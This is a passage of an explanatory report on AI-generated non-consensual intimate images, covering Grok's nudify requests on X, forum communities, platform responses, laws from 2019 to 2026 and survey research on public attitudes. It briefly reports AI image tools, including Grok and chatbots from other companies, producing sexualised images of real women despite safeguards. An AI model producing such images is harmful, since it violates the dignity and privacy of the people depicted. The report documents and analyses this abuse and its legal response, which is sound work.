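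| DeepNude, June 2019 | A computer | One | 30 seconds | Free with watermark, or $50 |
| Telegram bot, 2020 | A phone | One | A short wait | Free, or about $1.50 for extras |
| Grok on X, early 2026 | An X account | One, often already on X | Probably under a minute | Free, then a subscription |

A forger still needs only one portrait, as in 1888, so the lasting change is in how much labour each fake takes. Le Grange Brown, the photographer accused that year, would have had to fit each head to a body by hand. The nine busiest Grok users made about 300 successful requests in five weeks, counting only those that appeared in a sample.

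People who make these images are also harder to catch than in Brown's day, because a student with a nudify tool needs only a phone and may never show the picture to anyone who would report him.

### Who the targets are

In the Grok study, 86 percent of conversations targeted a single person. Of the people targeted, 81 percent looked feminine, which still leaves a larger share of men than in the 2019 count. Donald Trump was the third most common named target, and Musk was also on the list.

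About a quarter of the targets were content creators, another quarter were celebrities, and 23 percent were private individuals. These shares are uncertain because the AI model's labels for the targets matched the researchers' labels only 52 percent of the time. The researchers think they may have undercounted private individuals.

Private people seem to be much more common targets on anonymous forums than on X, where men mostly asked for pictures of women they could see on the site. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from a 4chan board devoted to sexual requests and found that 86 percent asked for synthetic intimate images. Most of these requests seemed to concern private people. The men brought photographs of women they knew, whom they often described as their girlfriends,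 wives, coworkers or classmates.

Politicians are the best-studied group of public figures. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched for 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 of the women (one in 14) and nine of the men (one in 500) "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The women were 33 times as likely as the men to be affected, after adjustment for differences such as age and prominence.

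*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the European Parliament, shows how broad the phrase "associated with" is. It searched 200 websites for all 720 members in late September. Its headline finding is that 50 members were depicted in or associated with such material, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. But it found live manipulated images of only eight members, all women, which is about 3 percent of the women in the Parliament.

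Another 22 members appeared on what the researchers call gateway pages, which put a politician's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudify tool. These pages encourage visitors to make a fake nude but don't contain one. Many of the other results were leftover entries in Google's index for pages that had disappeared or perhaps never held any images. The researchers chose not to download any images, so they classified the results without examining the pictures closely.

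The smaller number is the better measure of how many members had fake nudes on these sites, while the larger one better measures how many have reason to worry. The Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, wrote in response, "Instead of silencing us, this makes us louder," as quoted in Tech Times UK's *EU Women Politicians Targeted by Sick AI 'Nudifier' Apps* (2026).

### Who keeps production going

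Although nudify tools take no skill, a more technical community still makes its own images with software that runs on home computers. Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. Contributors to 4chan shared image models, instructions and 156 small add-on files that adapt a model to one person's appearance, targeting 141 female celebrities in all. Making such a file can take as few as 20 pictures, whereas a face swap took hundreds in 2017.

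Reddit was more of a market. The researchers found links to 54 commercial nudify services there, many in posts advertising them.

Experienced members of the 4chan community also recruit newcomers by answering their questions, fixing their technical problems and collecting guides for them. The researchers linked these informal teachers to 56 percent of the cases in which a newcomer went on to create images. This suggests that lack of skill is still a barrier in this community, and that a fairly small number of helpful people keep lowering it. Many members knew about the new laws against synthetic intimate images but weren't worried about them.

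### What companies did

Most companies have acted late or only in part. Telegram and VK, the Russian social network that carried ads for the 2020 bot, hadn't replied to Ajder and colleagues when their report came out. Apple and Google have rules for their app stores, but Medeiros and colleagues cite investigations that found more than 100 nudify apps there.

X was slow even when victims complained. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier test in which researchers reported intimate images to X. In three weeks, X removed none of the images reported through its form for non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported as copyright violations. Copyright reports rarely help the victim of a fake, who usually doesn't own the copyright in it.

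Google's search results for ten members of the European Parliament still listed a site nearly four months after authorities seized it. The site's pictures were gone, but anyone searching for those politicians could still learn that the pictures had existed.

American state attorneys general have asked payment firms to stop serving the trade. The evidence that this works is mixed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that one large repository of image models turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment firms dropped it. The repository also adopted a policy on models that imitate real people, which Medeiros and colleagues consider proof that hosting services can act effectively. Model makers' safeguards have gaps too. Ding and colleagues cite reports of users getting chatbots from two other leading companies to put women in bikinis.

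### Did closures reduce supply?

The best test so far comes from two events in spring 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a week later MrDeepFakes shut down, saying that a critical service provider had stopped serving it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened next on 4chan and two other forums, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them.

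They predicted activity in each forum's AI or fakes section from a mix of its other pornographic sections, weighted to match the section's earlier activity. If the law or the closure had deterred people, posts should have fallen below the prediction. Instead, over the next 23 weeks, weekly posts exceeded the prediction by an average of 737 in Website A's section, 3,294 on 4chan's request board and 103 in Website B's AI section. Two other sections of Website B showed no significant change.

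Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also write that the events caused some of these increases, which is harder to accept. Website A's rise began in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. AI image tools were also improving and spreading throughout 2025, which would have increased posts in AI sections faster than in other pornographic sections even if Congress had done nothing. And the two events came too close together for the study to separate their effects. The study is still good evidence that neither event produced a general fall on the forums that remained.

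The study didn't subtract what was lost when MrDeepFakes closed, but that loss was probably too small to have reduced the total. An earlier count found 48,734 posts on MrDeepFakes, probably fewer than 200 a week over the years it was open. Website A's unexpected growth alone was several times that. MrDeepFakes itself had opened a week after Reddit closed the original forum in 2018, so its users had already seen one closure fail.

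The study ended in September 2025, eight months before the Act required platforms to remove reported images. It could therefore test whether the prospect of a law and the loss of one famous site would deter people, but not whether enforcement would.

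## Laws against synthetic intimate images, 2019–2026

When the nudify app DeepNude went on sale on 23 June 2019, apparently no American state had a law in force aimed at AI-made nudes. By December 2026, a person in England could go to prison for sharing a synthetic intimate image, making one, asking someone else to make one, or supplying the software. Legislators mostly dealt with sharing first, then making, then the tools. Sharing is easier for a woman to complain about, since she may never learn of a picture that stays on a stranger's phone.

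### The first state laws

Virginia's law came into force on 1 July 2019, eight days after DeepNude's launch. It extended an existing offence, maliciously sharing authentic intimate images, to images created or altered to show a recognisable person. The extension was quick to draft, but it kept the requirement that the sharer intended to coerce, harass or intimidate. Someone who put an actress's face into a pornographic video for fellow enthusiasts could argue that he did not intend to harass her.

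California passed a civil law the same year. The subject of a sexually explicit fake could sue the person who made and disclosed it, or anyone who passed it on knowing that she hadn't consented. She didn't have to prove malice, though malice raised the maximum fixed damages from $30,000 to $150,000. A disclaimer on the picture was no defence, so the law also protected victims of labelled fakes, whom the older tort of false light probably didn't help. Victims still had to find the maker and pay a lawyer.

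By May 2026 almost every US state had some criminal rule on deepfakes, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* (2026). The rules vary a good deal. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a legal comparison written for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) reports that Texas punishes producing or distributing a sexual deepfake with up to a year in prison, while in Florida generating or requesting one can bring five years in prison.

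### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the federal TAKE IT DOWN bill in 2024, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The Act made it a crime for individuals to publish intimate images without consent and required platforms to remove such images on request.

The crime is knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is authentic or a "digital forgery". For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the picture is not a matter of public concern and that publishing it was meant to cause harm or did. This wording is largely what campaigners such as Mary Anne Franks wanted, because they opposed requiring malice. A student who posts a fake nude of a classmate as a joke can be guilty if it harms the classmate. The maximum sentence is two years if the subject is an adult. Threatening to publish is also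 a crime, but making a fake and keeping it is not.

The removal duty began a year later, on 19 May 2026. It applies to websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' posts. Once a platform receives a valid request from the person in a picture, it has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) points out that nobody knows what "reasonable efforts" means. The limit to "identical" copies may matter more, because anyone with a nudify tool can make a slightly different nude from the same photograph within a minute.

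Critics of the Act mostly object to the removal duty. The duty has no exception for matters of public concern, although the crime does. A platform risks a penalty if it keeps a lawful picture after a complaint but risks nothing if it removes the picture in good faith, so a cautious company will remove whatever people report. Unlike American copyright law, the Act gives the person who posted the picture no right to reply. In *Kodak to Deepfakes* (2026), law professor Michael Goodyear reviews these criticisms and notes that many observers think the Act is probably unconstitutional.

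Trump added to this worry when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, because nobody was treated worse online. The law covers only intimate images, so he would have trouble using it against most satire. But crude sexual cartoons are a traditional way to satirize politicians, and Cavour and the Pope were both targets in the 1860s. A moderator with 48 hours to respond may remove such a cartoon without checking whether anyone could mistake it for a photograph.

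Victims can't sue a platform that ignores them. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can enforce the duty. It wrote to 15 large companies, including X, the week before the deadline, and opened a complaints website on the day of the deadline. On 20 May the FTC (2026) sent letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, warning of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation if they didn't comply.

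In these letters, the FTC accused the companies of failing to give people a way to request the removal of intimate images from their sites. It did not accuse them of breaking the law by digitally undressing people, because no federal law prohibited offering that service. A nudify company could presumably satisfy the FTC by adding a complaints form and removing the pictures that women reported, though most of the women pictured would not know their images were there.

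### Seizures and the first sentence

In June 2026 federal authorities seized two domains, CFake.com and SOCFake.com, which displayed fake nudes of famous women. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) describes this as the first domain seizure under the Act, which lets the government take property used to commit the offence. Italian police had alerted the Americans and shared their evidence with France. French police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice, whom they accused of helping to run CFake. French investigators reportedly counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, and 200,000 user accounts.

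CFake's landing page described its pictures as retouched and altered photographs of well-known people. Any celebrity who complained was asked in the site's terms why she felt disadvantaged when practically every other famous woman was there too. Because the Act covers only forgeries that could pass for authentic images, an operator might argue that nobody visiting a site with "fake" in its name was deceived. Prosecutors evidently thought that the Act covered a realistic picture however the site labelled it. They obtained warrants on that basis, but as with Marion Manola's injunction in 1890, nobody had yet argued the other side.

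On 14 September the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced that his office had seized 12 more deepfake sites under a 2023 New York law. According to *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026), his office believes this is the largest seizure of such sites in history. That can only be true if measured by the number of sites, since the 12 together showed about 1,200 people. Bragg said he could act against any site that people can open in Manhattan, which in practice is nearly all of them.

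Seizing a domain makes a collection harder to find but doesn't delete copies that users have saved. Both seizures mainly concerned celebrities, whose pictures collect on large public sites. Most of the 4chan requests seemed to concern private women, and there is often no site to seize when a man sends a fake nude of a coworker to three friends.

The first person convicted under the Act, James Strahler, received a 15-year sentence in September 2026, far more than the two-year maximum for publishing a picture of an adult. His case also involved authentic images and threats of violence against many victims, and his devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some of them real and others made with AI. His sentence is therefore a poor guide to how a court would punish someone who posted one fake nude. According to Orrick, federal prosecutors in New York had arrested two other people by the time the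 removal duty took effect.

### Making an image becomes a crime in England and Wales

England and Wales also began by criminalising the sharing of intimate images. The College of Policing's *Sharing photographs or film of people in an intimate state* dates the current offences to 31 January 2024. They cover pictures that only appear to show someone in an intimate state, which includes fakes.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* then made it a crime to create a "purported intimate image" of another adult without her consent, unless the maker reasonably believed she consented. The image must look like a photograph or film and appear to show her in an intimate state. Prosecutors don't have to prove the maker wanted to upset her, found the picture arousing or showed it to anybody. A realistic nude with "FAKE" stamped in the corner probably qualifies, but a cartoon doesn't. Someone who only crops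 or brightens a real nude doesn't commit this offence, because the edit exposes nothing new.

Requesting such an image is a separate crime. A man who posts a colleague's photograph on a forum and asks for a nude is guilty even if nobody answers, and no matter where in the world the people he asks are. Accepting someone's offer to make one also counts as a request.

Both offences carry up to six months in prison, and only magistrates' courts can try them. Prosecutors normally have six months to bring a case in those courts, but Parliament gave them up to three years for these offences, as long as they act within six months of having enough evidence. This helps victims who discover an image long after someone made it. Defendants can argue that they had a "reasonable excuse", a defence the government must review within two years because it is unclear what it will cover.

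The English law goes about as far as McGlynn and Toparlak wanted when they called the making of these images a new voyeurism. It applies to faked nudes the kind of restriction that a failed American bill of 1912 would have applied to every kind of faked photograph. Parliament limited the offence to intimate images that look real, so it doesn't cover a tourist who adds himself to a picture of the prime minister. This limit avoids most of the problems that made the 1912 bill easy to attack.

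Parliament passed the law in June 2025, but the government didn't bring the offences into force until 6 February 2026. When asked to explain the delay, the justice minister Levitt (2026) replied that the government needed time to manage the law's impacts (*Intimate Image Abuse*). Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) notes that critics accused the government of acting too slowly, and says the scandal over Grok's pictures on X prompted it to act. The dates support that explanation. On 15 January, another minister, Davies-Jones (2026), told a parliamentary committee that she had signed the necessary regulations that day, and referred to intense public concern (*Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*).

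The rest of the United Kingdom was behind as of late August 2026. Scotland had consulted on similar offences, and Northern Ireland's justice minister was planning to add them to a bill.

### South Korea and Denmark

South Korea punishes makers much more severely. In August 2024 the public learned of Telegram chat rooms, many organised by school or university, in which members exchanged synthetic nudes of women they knew. The next month the National Assembly changed the law so that prosecutors no longer need to prove that someone who made such an image intended to distribute it. According to Bailie, the maximum sentence for making one is seven years, 14 times the English maximum. Buying, saving, possessing or watching one can be punished by up to three years in prison.

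Few other countries punish people for viewing synthetic intimate images. South Korea's law fits its earlier decision to punish people who watch illegally filmed material, and it treats a fabricated image as equivalent to a captured one. It also makes offenders of the many chat room members who viewed images but never made any, and there are far more of them than the police can investigate.

Denmark's government instead chose copyright law. In 2025 it announced a plan to give everyone a right over realistic digital imitations of their face, body and voice, so that people could demand the removal of deepfakes shared without their consent. The right would cover clothed pictures and faked speech as well as nudes. Bailie found in late August 2026 that Denmark had only prepared the amendments, although many news reports had treated the plan as law. People were still debating whether copyright was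 the right framework and whether the country needed new rules.

### Banning the tool

To enforce a law against making synthetic intimate images, police must find each maker. By 2026 legislators were also trying to stop companies and hobbyists from supplying the tools used to make them.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "generator of purported intimate images". The offence has applied since 29 June 2026 and carries up to three years in prison, six times the maximum for using such a tool. A generator can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", a definition that seems to cover the small add-on files that 4chan users share to make an image model imitate a particular celebrity.

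The test is whether a reasonable person would think the supplier was providing the tool for this use, so a company can't avoid liability by writing "for entertainment only" on its website. Suppliers have a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people from using the tool to make intimate images without consent. Web hosts aren't liable if they didn't know what a customer had stored and remove it promptly once they find out. Company directors who consented to the offence are guilty along with the company.

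DeepNude would clearly have broken this law. Grok is a harder case because people use it for many other things, and a jury would first have to decide whether xAI supplied it for making intimate images. If the jury decided that it had, xAI could point to the restrictions it introduced in January 2026. Prosecutors could reply that Grok was still producing such images in February and March, though that was before the offence existed.

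The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives chief police officers ten pages of guidance on the offence, its defences, the exemptions for internet companies and the liability of directors. The Home Office published it on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence took effect. The guidance isn't law, so the courts will have to decide what counts as a reasonable step.

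The European Union more recently banned nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus added them to the AI Act's short list of prohibited uses of AI, and the European Commission announced that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Act governs companies that put AI systems on the European market, wherever they are based, and people and organisations that use AI in their work. A company that breaks one of its prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

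The Act doesn't generally cover people who use AI for private purposes. A boy in Lyon who uses an app to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph is therefore subject to French law but not the EU ban, while the company that sold him the app is subject to both. A separate EU directive requires every member state to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but lets each country decide whether to criminalise making them. The Netherlands already punishes making them with up to a year in prison.

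### Minnesota and xAI

Minnesota's governor signed a ban on nudification technology on 7 May 2026, and it was due to take effect on 1 August. The ban applies to the services that alter the pictures, such as Grok, so xAI sued in late July to have it struck down.

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, thinks nudify apps are vile but that xAI is right about the law. In *Nudify stories* he writes that people should shun those who use the apps, but that the "shunning here is still catching up to the technology" and a badly drafted law won't speed it up. He mainly objects that the ban applies even if the person in the picture consents. Kathryn Tewson, a legal commentator he quotes, describes uploading a picture of herself in a sundress and asking Grok to put her in a bikini. The law's list of intimate parts, borrowed from the state's sexual assault code, includes the inner thigh,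 so on her reading Grok would break the law by complying.

xAI's lawyers add that the law has no exemption for art, medicine or politics, doesn't require anyone to share the picture, and doesn't protect companies that try to prevent misuse. They compare it with Minnesota's law on authentic intimate images, which the state's supreme court upheld in *State v. Casillas* partly because it had such exemptions.

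Some of these omissions are easier to defend than others. A law about tools has to apply before anyone shares a picture, or it would only repeat the laws on sharing. Ignoring consent is also practical, because a company can't tell whether the woman in a photograph has agreed or is the user herself, and a user who wants to abuse her will tick a box saying she consented. But the British law handles this problem by protecting companies that take all reasonable steps, and Minnesota could have done the same. The lack of any exemption for medicine or art is hard to excuse.

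In September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues, without deciding whether it violates the First Amendment. According to Masnick and Moody's *Nudification stories*, his short ruling concentrated on xAI's delay. A company seeking an urgent order must show that it will suffer irreparable harm without one, and the judge found this hard to believe because xAI had waited until days before the law took effect. Masnick objects that xAI sued within three months of the signing, which is normal for a constitutional challenge, and that the precedent the judge cited involved a six-year delay. That criticism seems fair. The law remains in force for now, but a court may well strike it down after considering its wording. Masnick fears that people would then wrongly conclude that the courts had approved the apps.

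### Why British investigations stall

Police have had difficulty enforcing the new British offences against the people who used Grok. IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026) reported on 29 September that police had failed to identify or prosecute suspects in several cases, including that of Jess Davies. Victims said that requests to X for information went unanswered. Some of the users were anonymous and others seemed to be abroad.

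X posted Grok's pictures publicly, so police could often see what a user had asked for and when, but not who owned the account. Only X could tell them that, and British police can't easily compel an American company to hand over its records.

Official figures provide little evidence of how many women complained. North Yorkshire Police searched the crimes it recorded between August 2025 and 19 January 2026 for the word "Grok" and found no matches. But making a fake nude of an adult wasn't yet a crime in that period, and the force searched only two text fields.

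Since users are so hard to reach, some victims and governments have taken legal action against the company behind Grok. In July 2026, Jess Asato, a Labour member of parliament, asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, as Stanciuc reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026). In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They accuse it of misleading consumers about the safety of its products and deliberately giving Grok weak safeguards to attract users, according to Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026). The states' claims are based on older consumer protection laws that contain nothing about nudes.

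English privacy law might help as well. Moosavian (2026) argues in *Saving 'Souls'* that people should be able to sue over intrusive deepfakes for misuse of private information, the main English privacy tort. Judges already apply this tort to false written claims about someone's private life, so it would be illogical to exclude false pictures. The tort also allows injunctions against anonymous uploaders. But Moosavian acknowledges that the courts would first have to clarify how far they protect a person's image for its own sake, and would need new rules to protect satire.

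### The right to sue in America

The DEFIANCE Act would extend the federal right to sue over authentic intimate images to synthetic ones, with fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 in cases connected with assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed it in 2024 and again in January 2026, after the Grok scandal. YAC News, an outlet hostile to the Republican leadership, reported on 26 November 2026 that the House had still not scheduled a vote (*GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media*). If the House does not vote before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill's supporters will have to start again in the next Congress.

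Goodyear thinks a suitable right already exists in the right of publicity, which lets people control the use of their name, image and likeness. He bases this on the Kodak era, when, in his account, cheap cameras and the mass press took away people's control over their own image. Warren and Brandeis responded with a right that protected dignity as well as financial interests. He argues that generative AI and the internet have taken away that control on a larger scale, so courts should restore the right to its original purpose.

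Warren and Brandeis were defending privacy, whereas the right of publicity began with baseball players' pictures and was about money from the start. Goodyear is proposing to merge two rights that developed separately. That could still be a good idea, but it doesn't have a century of precedent behind it.

A claimant usually has to show that someone used her identity without consent, to his own commercial advantage, and injured her. Most victims of synthetic nudes could not show a commercial advantage, a requirement that also limited New York's law of 1903. Goodyear proposes dropping the word "commercial". California's courts already accept any kind of advantage, and he argues that people who make these images nearly always gain something, even if only gratification or revenge. This would work for the victims, but if gratification counts as an advantage, so does a comedian's enjoyment of his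 own impression, and the requirement no longer excludes anyone.

Goodyear's most original argument is that the right of publicity could make platforms liable to victims whose complaints they ignore. Section 230, the American law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, makes an exception for intellectual property claims. If the right of publicity is intellectual property, platforms would have the same reason to remove fake nudes as to remove pirated films.

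Courts disagree on whether Section 230's exception for intellectual property law covers the right of publicity, which is a matter of state law. The federal appeals court that covers California, home to many of the largest platforms, has held that the exception applies only to federal intellectual property law. Another appeals court, in Philadelphia, let a newsreader sue Facebook in 2021 over an advertisement that used her picture. Congress could settle the matter with the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness, but it was still a bill when Goodyear wrote in March 2026. The disagreement matters less for Grok, because the company's own software made and posted those pictures, and Section 230 protects a website only from liability for what other people provide.

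Goodyear believes his approach would pose less risk to free speech than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because courts already have several tests for weighing the right of publicity against the First Amendment, and because a system modelled on copyright would let the person who posted a picture contest its removal. The chance to contest removal is a real improvement, but the existing tests may not suit nudes. California's highest court devised one of them in 2001 for a case about drawings of the Three Stooges on T-shirts. Under that test, courts consider whether the artist has added enough to turn a likeness into something new. A nudify tool might pass because it adds an entire body, even though that addition is exactly what the victim objects to.

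The proposal would most help people whom current laws don't cover. Goodyear mentions a Baltimore educator who received death threats after somebody faked a recording of the educator making racist remarks. No law on intimate images could cover that case. For a synthetic nude, the DEFIANCE Act would be simpler to use, since the victim wouldn't have to argue about commerce or intellectual property. Neither the proposal nor the Act would help her much against an anonymous user or a teenager with no money.

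### How long the law took

The delay in passing laws against making or sharing synthetic intimate images is best measured from November 2017, when the first face swaps appeared on Reddit. For laws against the tools used to make them, the better starting point is June 2019, when DeepNude launched.

| Law | What it prohibits | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Malicious sharing | July 2019 | 1 year 8 months |
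| England and Wales | Sharing | January 2024 | 6 years 3 months |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishing online | May 2025 | 7 years 6 months |
| England and Wales | Making or requesting | February 2026 | 8 years 3 months |
| England and Wales | Supplying a generator | June 2026 | 7 years |
| Minnesota | Providing nudification | August 2026 | 7 years 1 month |
| European Union | Nudification apps | December 2026 | 7 years 5 months |

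This is faster than New York's statute of 1903, which came 15 years after the first Kodak. It looks much slower when measured from the first faked nudes of the 1860s. Virginia was quick because it only had to add a few words to an existing law, much as Massachusetts did with upskirting. The slowest law in the table is the one against making an image, under which a person may be punished for something they did alone and showed to nobody.

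Scandals sped up legal change, as they had after Abigail Roberson lost her case in 1902. South Korea changed its law within about a month of the Telegram revelations, and the British government brought into force an offence passed seven months earlier once Grok's pictures were in the news. Making synthetic intimate images had already been common in both countries for years.

Users are already posting images that the new laws may not cover. Cole describes a fashion on X for slightly altered images of famous women, with a lower neckline or a different figure but no nudity. On 2 December 2026 the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) asked for views on degrading images of women that "do not necessarily need to be intimate". Its examples include pictures taken with smart glasses to shame someone and ordinary photographs reposted with sexual comments.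 A law against these would be much harder to write, because the picture itself may be legal to take and post.

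## How people judge fake intimate images and change their behaviour

Surveys suggest that most people condemn making and sharing synthetic intimate images but are more forgiving of those who look for them. If people instead saw these images as many see internet piracy, as illegal but not very wrong, the new laws would have to rely almost entirely on the police. Researchers have rarely asked the same question twice, so it is harder to tell whether opinion is becoming stricter or more relaxed.

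### Making, sharing and looking

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) analyses survey answers from 16,693 adults in Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain and the United States. YouGov ran the survey in May and June 2023, before the fakes of Taylor Swift, the South Korean chat rooms and Grok's image editor made the subject famous. Only 28 percent of respondents knew even a little about "deepfake pornography". The researchers gave everyone a short description of face-swapped videos, which didn't mention nudify tools.

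Respondents then rated a list of acts on a scale from -2 (the law should certainly allow it) to 2 (the law should certainly punish it), with 0 meaning they weren't sure. The average was above zero for every act in every country. Sharing a fake of an ordinary person scored 0.68 points higher than viewing one, and viewing scored lowest. Paying someone to make a fake scored 0.33 points higher than making it oneself, perhaps because respondents thought paying showed more determination to do harm. The researchers had expected more leniency when the victim was a celebrity, but the difference was a negligible 0.03 points.

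Respondents judged real images more severely than fakes, but the gap was about half as large for sharing images as for making them. Secretly filming or photographing someone scored 0.56 points higher than making a fake, while sharing a real image scored 0.27 points higher than sharing a fake one.

Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had made a synthetic video of them without their knowledge. Each person read three of 18 scenarios, which varied the maker (a partner or a stranger), the content (a sexual act, a sport or the person saying something) and the purpose (harm, entertainment or sexual pleasure). In the median scenario, 90 percent thought it unacceptable to make the video and about 94 percent to share it, but only 53 percent thought it unacceptable to seek it out.

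Those medians include the sports videos, so they probably understate opposition to sexual fakes. Even in the mildest sexual scenario, where a partner makes the video for their own pleasure, 82 percent objected to making it. Only 32 percent objected when a partner made a sports video for entertainment.

People objected to fake intimate images even when they accepted real ones. Of 154 people who read a sexual scenario involving a partner, 116 thought it totally acceptable for a couple to make real intimate images together, but none thought it totally acceptable for a partner to make a fake one without asking. The most common reason people gave for objecting was lack of consent, and one person called the fake "a violation of my body".

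Respondents may have been lenient towards people who seek out fakes partly because of the question's wording. Brigham and colleagues described someone searching online for a description of the video, and respondents may have imagined that this person didn't know the video was fake or that its subject objected. But Umbach and colleagues also found that people condemned viewing least, with a different method and a far larger sample, so the leniency is probably real. This suggests that South Korea's penalties for viewers have less public support than its penalties for makers.

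More recent studies add detail but don't contradict these findings. *It's still abuse* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) used scenarios to survey 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents' judgements depended on who the victim was, the victim's relationship to the maker, and what the maker did with the image. According to PsyPost, another recent study by Umbach and colleagues found that people who make such images often regard doing so as a joke. The researchers worry about the "seeming normalization" of viewing the images.

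### Does a label make a fake less wrong?

Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, asked a representative sample of American adults to judge deepfake videos, some of which were labelled as fictional. The label made people see non-sexual videos as substantially less wrong, but it did not change how they judged pornographic ones.

This suggests that people object to most fakes because they deceive, and to sexual fakes for some other reason as well. That view is closer to California's rule that a disclaimer is no defence than to the French law of 1970, which allowed any montage if its publisher disclosed that it was one. But the experiment measured how harshly people judge the video and its maker, so it doesn't show whether people who condemn a labelled fake also think less of the woman in it.

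In a follow-up, Kugler and Pace found that people considered fake pornography as harmful as leaked real images and slightly more blameworthy. Sharing real images scored higher in the ten-country survey, but the surveys asked about different things, and both differences were modest. People can think two acts equally harmful and still want the police to concentrate on one of them.

Sympathy depends partly on who the victim is. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia sexualised deepfakes that differed only in the victim's gender and race. Participants in all three countries thought that both making and sharing the images harmed women more than men. Male victims may therefore find it harder to be taken seriously, although men in the 2023 survey were more likely than women to say that someone had made or threatened to share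 a fake of them.

Judgments also depend on who is judging. PsyPost (2022) describes an experiment in which 290 people in the United Kingdom read about a man or woman whose rejected admirer had made and shared a fake sexual image of them. Participants who scored higher on a measure of psychopathy were more likely to blame the victim, less likely to see any harm, and more willing to make such an image themselves. Strong public disapproval may do little to restrain such people, and the Grok study showed how much damage a few persistent users can do.

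### Teenagers and young men

*Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a report by Thorn, an American charity that works against child sexual abuse, describes a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024. In it, 84 percent said deepfake nudes harm the person shown, 7 percent said it depends and 9 percent said they do not. If familiarity led to acceptance, teenagers and young men should be among the first to accept these images.

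Thorn's survey, which asked about harm, found a small gap between the sexes. Among 18- to 20-year-olds, 81 percent of men and 84 percent of women thought the images harmful. The widest gap was among 13- and 14-year-olds, at 82 percent of boys and 90 percent of girls. In the ten-country survey of adults, which asked about crime, women rated viewing fakes almost 0.6 points higher than men did on the scale from -2 to 2. The two results are compatible because a young man may accept that a fake nude hurts its subject and still not want anyone arrested for looking at it.

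Of the 102 young people who saw no harm, 28 percent said this was because the images are fake. A 16-year-old girl thought that once everyone knows this, "all feelings of panic and fear are gone". Those who saw harm gave a wider range of reasons. Emotional damage came up in 31 percent of their answers, damage to reputation in 30 percent, and the risk that people would believe the image in 25 percent. A 19-year-old woman wrote that fakes affect people "the same way as normal ones".

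These answers were short and unprompted, so someone who wrote only about reputation may have assumed that viewers would be fooled. Even so, most young people who saw harm did not mention deception.

### Is the norm changing?

None of these surveys can show a norm changing, because each records opinion at one moment. The 9 percent of young people who see no harm in fake nudes could reflect an older indifference or the beginning of acceptance. Comparing age groups doesn't show which, since teenagers may change their minds as they get older. Comparing different surveys is even less reliable. The questions, samples and technology all changed between Kugler and Pace's study and Brigham and colleagues' study, and any of these changes could explain a difference in results.

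The clearest evidence of a change in opinion would come from asking similar people the same question in different years. Nobody seems to have published such a series on how adults judge synthetic intimate images. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) also reports on more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, but it appears to reuse the 2023 survey. The 2026 study by Henry and colleagues used scenarios instead of the earlier list of acts and included the United Kingdom, which the 2023 survey did not.

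The best trend data concern real nudes and American children. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,003 people aged 9 to 17, which included several questions the charity has repeated since 2019. Asked who is to blame if someone's nude picture gets out, 35 percent entirely or mostly blamed the person in the picture, down from 49 percent in 2019. The share who put all the blame on the person who passed it on rose from 40 to 53 percent. The share of teenagers who thought it normal for people their age to send each other nudes fell from 39 to 23 percent.

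These changes are too large to be chance, though the samples came from volunteer panels, whose members may differ from other children and from year to year. The share who admitted passing on someone else's nude fell from 10 percent to 3 percent in a single year, which is suspiciously fast for a change in behaviour. Some children may have become less willing to admit it. That would still suggest a stricter norm, since people tend to hide what they expect others to condemn.

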